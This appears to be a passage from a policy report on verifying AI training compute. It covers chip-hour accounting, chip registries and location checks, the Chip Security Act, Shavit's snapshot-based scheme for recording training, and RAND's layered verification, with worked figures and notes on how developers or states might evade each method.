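Methods that rely on witnesses inside a project need no new technology and should work fairly well against a large company. They are likely to work less well against a state, which can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Automation is also weakening these methods everywhere, because a project that needs fewer engineers has fewer potential witnesses.

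### Do the chip-hours add up?

A regulator that knows how many chips a developer has can ask it to account for all of the chips' time. Suppose a developer owns 32,500 H100s and reports one training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, its chips provide 32,500 × 2,160 = 70.2 million chip-hours.

The reported run is the only entry below that has to be converted from FLOP. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Following a formula from Baker and colleagues, the run accounts for

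9 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (1.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour) ≈ 6.3 million chip-hours.

| Use of the chips | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 70.2 |
| Idle or under repair, according to power meters | 7.0 |
| Answering users | 38.0 |
| Experiments | 8.0 |
| Reported training run | 6.3 |
| Unexplained | 10.9 |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours could have supplied about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to exceed the threshold even without the reported run. That doesn't prove the developer hid a training run, but the regulator would have good reason to ask for the logs. It would also have to check the other entries, for example by comparing the hours spent answering users with sales records.

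The developer might reply that its training was inefficient. At 18% utilisation, the average for Reflection AI's Beam, the reported run would account for 14.0 million chip-hours and leave only 3.2 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose that the regulator assume high utilisation, so that a developer can't explain away missing hours by claiming inefficiency. Some honest but inefficient developers would then fail the check. The regulator could help them become more efficient, or compare the chips' power use with the power the reported work should use.

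Accounting for chip-hours works less well for the largest developers. One per cent of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, would supply about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold. An auditor could therefore account for 99% of the company's chip-hours and still miss a reportable run. Baker and colleagues expect outside sensors to be most useful where it doesn't matter much if a small fraction of compute is undeclared.

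The method takes little work when a cloud company supplies the chip-hours. If a developer owns its chips, someone has to install and protect the meters. The method can check a state's training compute only if the state allows the meters and has no chips elsewhere.

### Where are the chips?

A registry would give each advanced chip a number and record who owns it from the factory until its destruction. This is more practical than registering most other products because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips. The work would fall mainly on data-centre operators, which already keep track of expensive equipment. Chips that manufacturers have already sold would be much harder to find. Ansari notes the concern that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a registry. Exempting people who own only a few chips would protect most private owners.

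A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is, without relying on its owner's word, by timing the chip's reply to a question. Only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored inside it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers can narrow down the region.

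Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimated that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has security features that could support these checks. The method should work against ordinary smugglers but would be less certain to work against a state that could extract the secret keys. Some proposals would also disable chips that can't prove their location. Many governments would reject that because it would give the country controlling the system power over their computers, but a location check can be useful without the ability to disable chips.

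The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted to places such as China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and could choose among location signals, periodic inspections and other methods. In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

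The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. Foster said Nvidia's staff had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but his account fits Brass and Aarne's finding that software alone could track the chips.

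Rehman criticises the word "periodic", because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can move chips beforehand. The objection is fair, and random dates would fix the problem. The larger limitation for training thresholds is that the act covers only exported chips and their location, so a regulator still wouldn't know what anyone had trained on them.

### Shavit's scheme for recording training

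*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme in which chips keep evidence of the training itself. The title refers to Chinchilla, a 2022 language model.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip pauses briefly and saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It also records a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that would change if anyone altered it.
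2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript, so it can't change the transcript later.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching copy and the transcript of the run it came from.
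5. A computer that both sides trust repeats a few short parts of the training. It starts from one saved copy of the model, applies the listed data, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match.

If the transcript passes, the inspectors can calculate the run's total compute from it. The developer's data and model never leave the trusted computer.

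Inspectors need to check only a small share of the chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days would occupy about 3,800 H100s at full speed, or 3.8% of a fleet of 100,000. By the end, about 95% of those chips would hold at least one snapshot. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of revealing the run, and 63 such chips give a 90% chance of finding at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.036)⁶³ ≈ 0.90.

Shavit's figure of 771 inspections a year applies to training runs that use at least twice the compute limit, because snapshots from before a run crosses the limit can't show a violation. Catching runs that exceed the limit by less requires checking more chips.

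The number of inspections grows with the number of chips. For ten million H100s, Shavit calculates about 77,000 inspections a year. The world's AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 15 million H100-equivalents, would require about 116,000. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes, that would take about 116 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The scheme also guards against splitting. Each run has to start from random parameters generated in an agreed way, so a developer can't present the second half of a long run as a new one.

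The last step is the least certain, because a developer might invent a transcript that passes the test. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the method, and Shavit leaves a reliable version as an open problem. One defence is to make developers record hashes of their data and settings before training starts, but in reinforcement learning much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. Shavit's scheme is therefore weakest for reinforcement learning, which now uses a large share of some models' compute.

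Some of the hardware exists. According to Ansari, the H100 can check that its built-in software comes from Nvidia, prove to another computer what it is running, and count its operations. It doesn't save the snapshots. New built-in software could let some chips do so, but others lack the necessary security features. The H100's designers also wanted to protect cloud customers from one another, not to stop an owner with physical access to the chip. Governments would still have to set up the registry and the trusted computers.

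Shavit gives no total cost, which matters because developers would accept an extra 1% much more readily than an extra 20%. They would pay for the pauses and for storing model copies that can each take up terabytes. Someone would also have to pay for repeating parts of the training.

The scheme is meant to work against states as well as companies. Ansari argues that even a state couldn't tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and that inspectors could find signs of the attempt. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing is more dangerous because it could affect every chip. Shavit recommends open security designs that all sides can examine, but this would not eliminate the risk.

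Other proposals would have the chip count its operations and report the total. This is simpler than recording a model's history, but a count alone doesn't show which model the operations belonged to. A separate processor in a sealed case could instead monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. That processor could come from a supplier the inspectors trust, though it might slow the chip down.

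### How the methods cover one another's gaps

No single method covers every chip and every kind of cheating. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, propose six layers of verification for countries that want to check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days needs about 3,250 H100s, which is near the lower end of what their system could detect.

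| Layer | What it can reveal | Main gap | What could cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The model, code and data in use | Flawed, compromised or older chips | Separate sensors, staff at the chip maker |
| Network devices that sample data passing between chips | Work that doesn't match the declared training | Encrypted traffic and connections they can't reach | Repeating parts of the training |
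| Power meters and other sensors | Chip-hours that nobody has explained | The identity of the model | Records from the chips |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | A small and loyal team | Sensors, chip registries |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People who lie well | Technical records |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, without the other side's consent | Evidence that other countries can't check | Inspections |

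Inspectors would have no meter in a data centre missing from every registry, but its builders and suppliers would know that it exists. Even if a company told only ten employees about a secret training run, the run would still use electricity and chip-hours.

Several layers of verification help only if they don't fail together. If three layers each missed 30% of violations for unrelated reasons, only 2.7% would escape all three. But a government that controlled both the chip factory and the staff could defeat two layers at once. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is more convincing for a company than for a state with its own chip industry.

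Costs differ greatly between the layers. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start quickly. Accurate accounting might require millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Replacing four million H100s that had inadequate security features would cost about $120 billion, based on figures from Baker and colleagues. Devices outside the chips would avoid that expense, but they could contain hidden functions for spying. Both sides would have to agree on the design, take random samples apart, and keep the devices off the internet.

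Chips that measure their own compute would also take years to introduce. A study that Ansari cites estimates 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough of them to come into use, or at least five and a half years in total. By then, at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, developers could use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that needs 10²⁶ today. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors would have to check more than 30 times as many chips for the same chance of detecting that training run.
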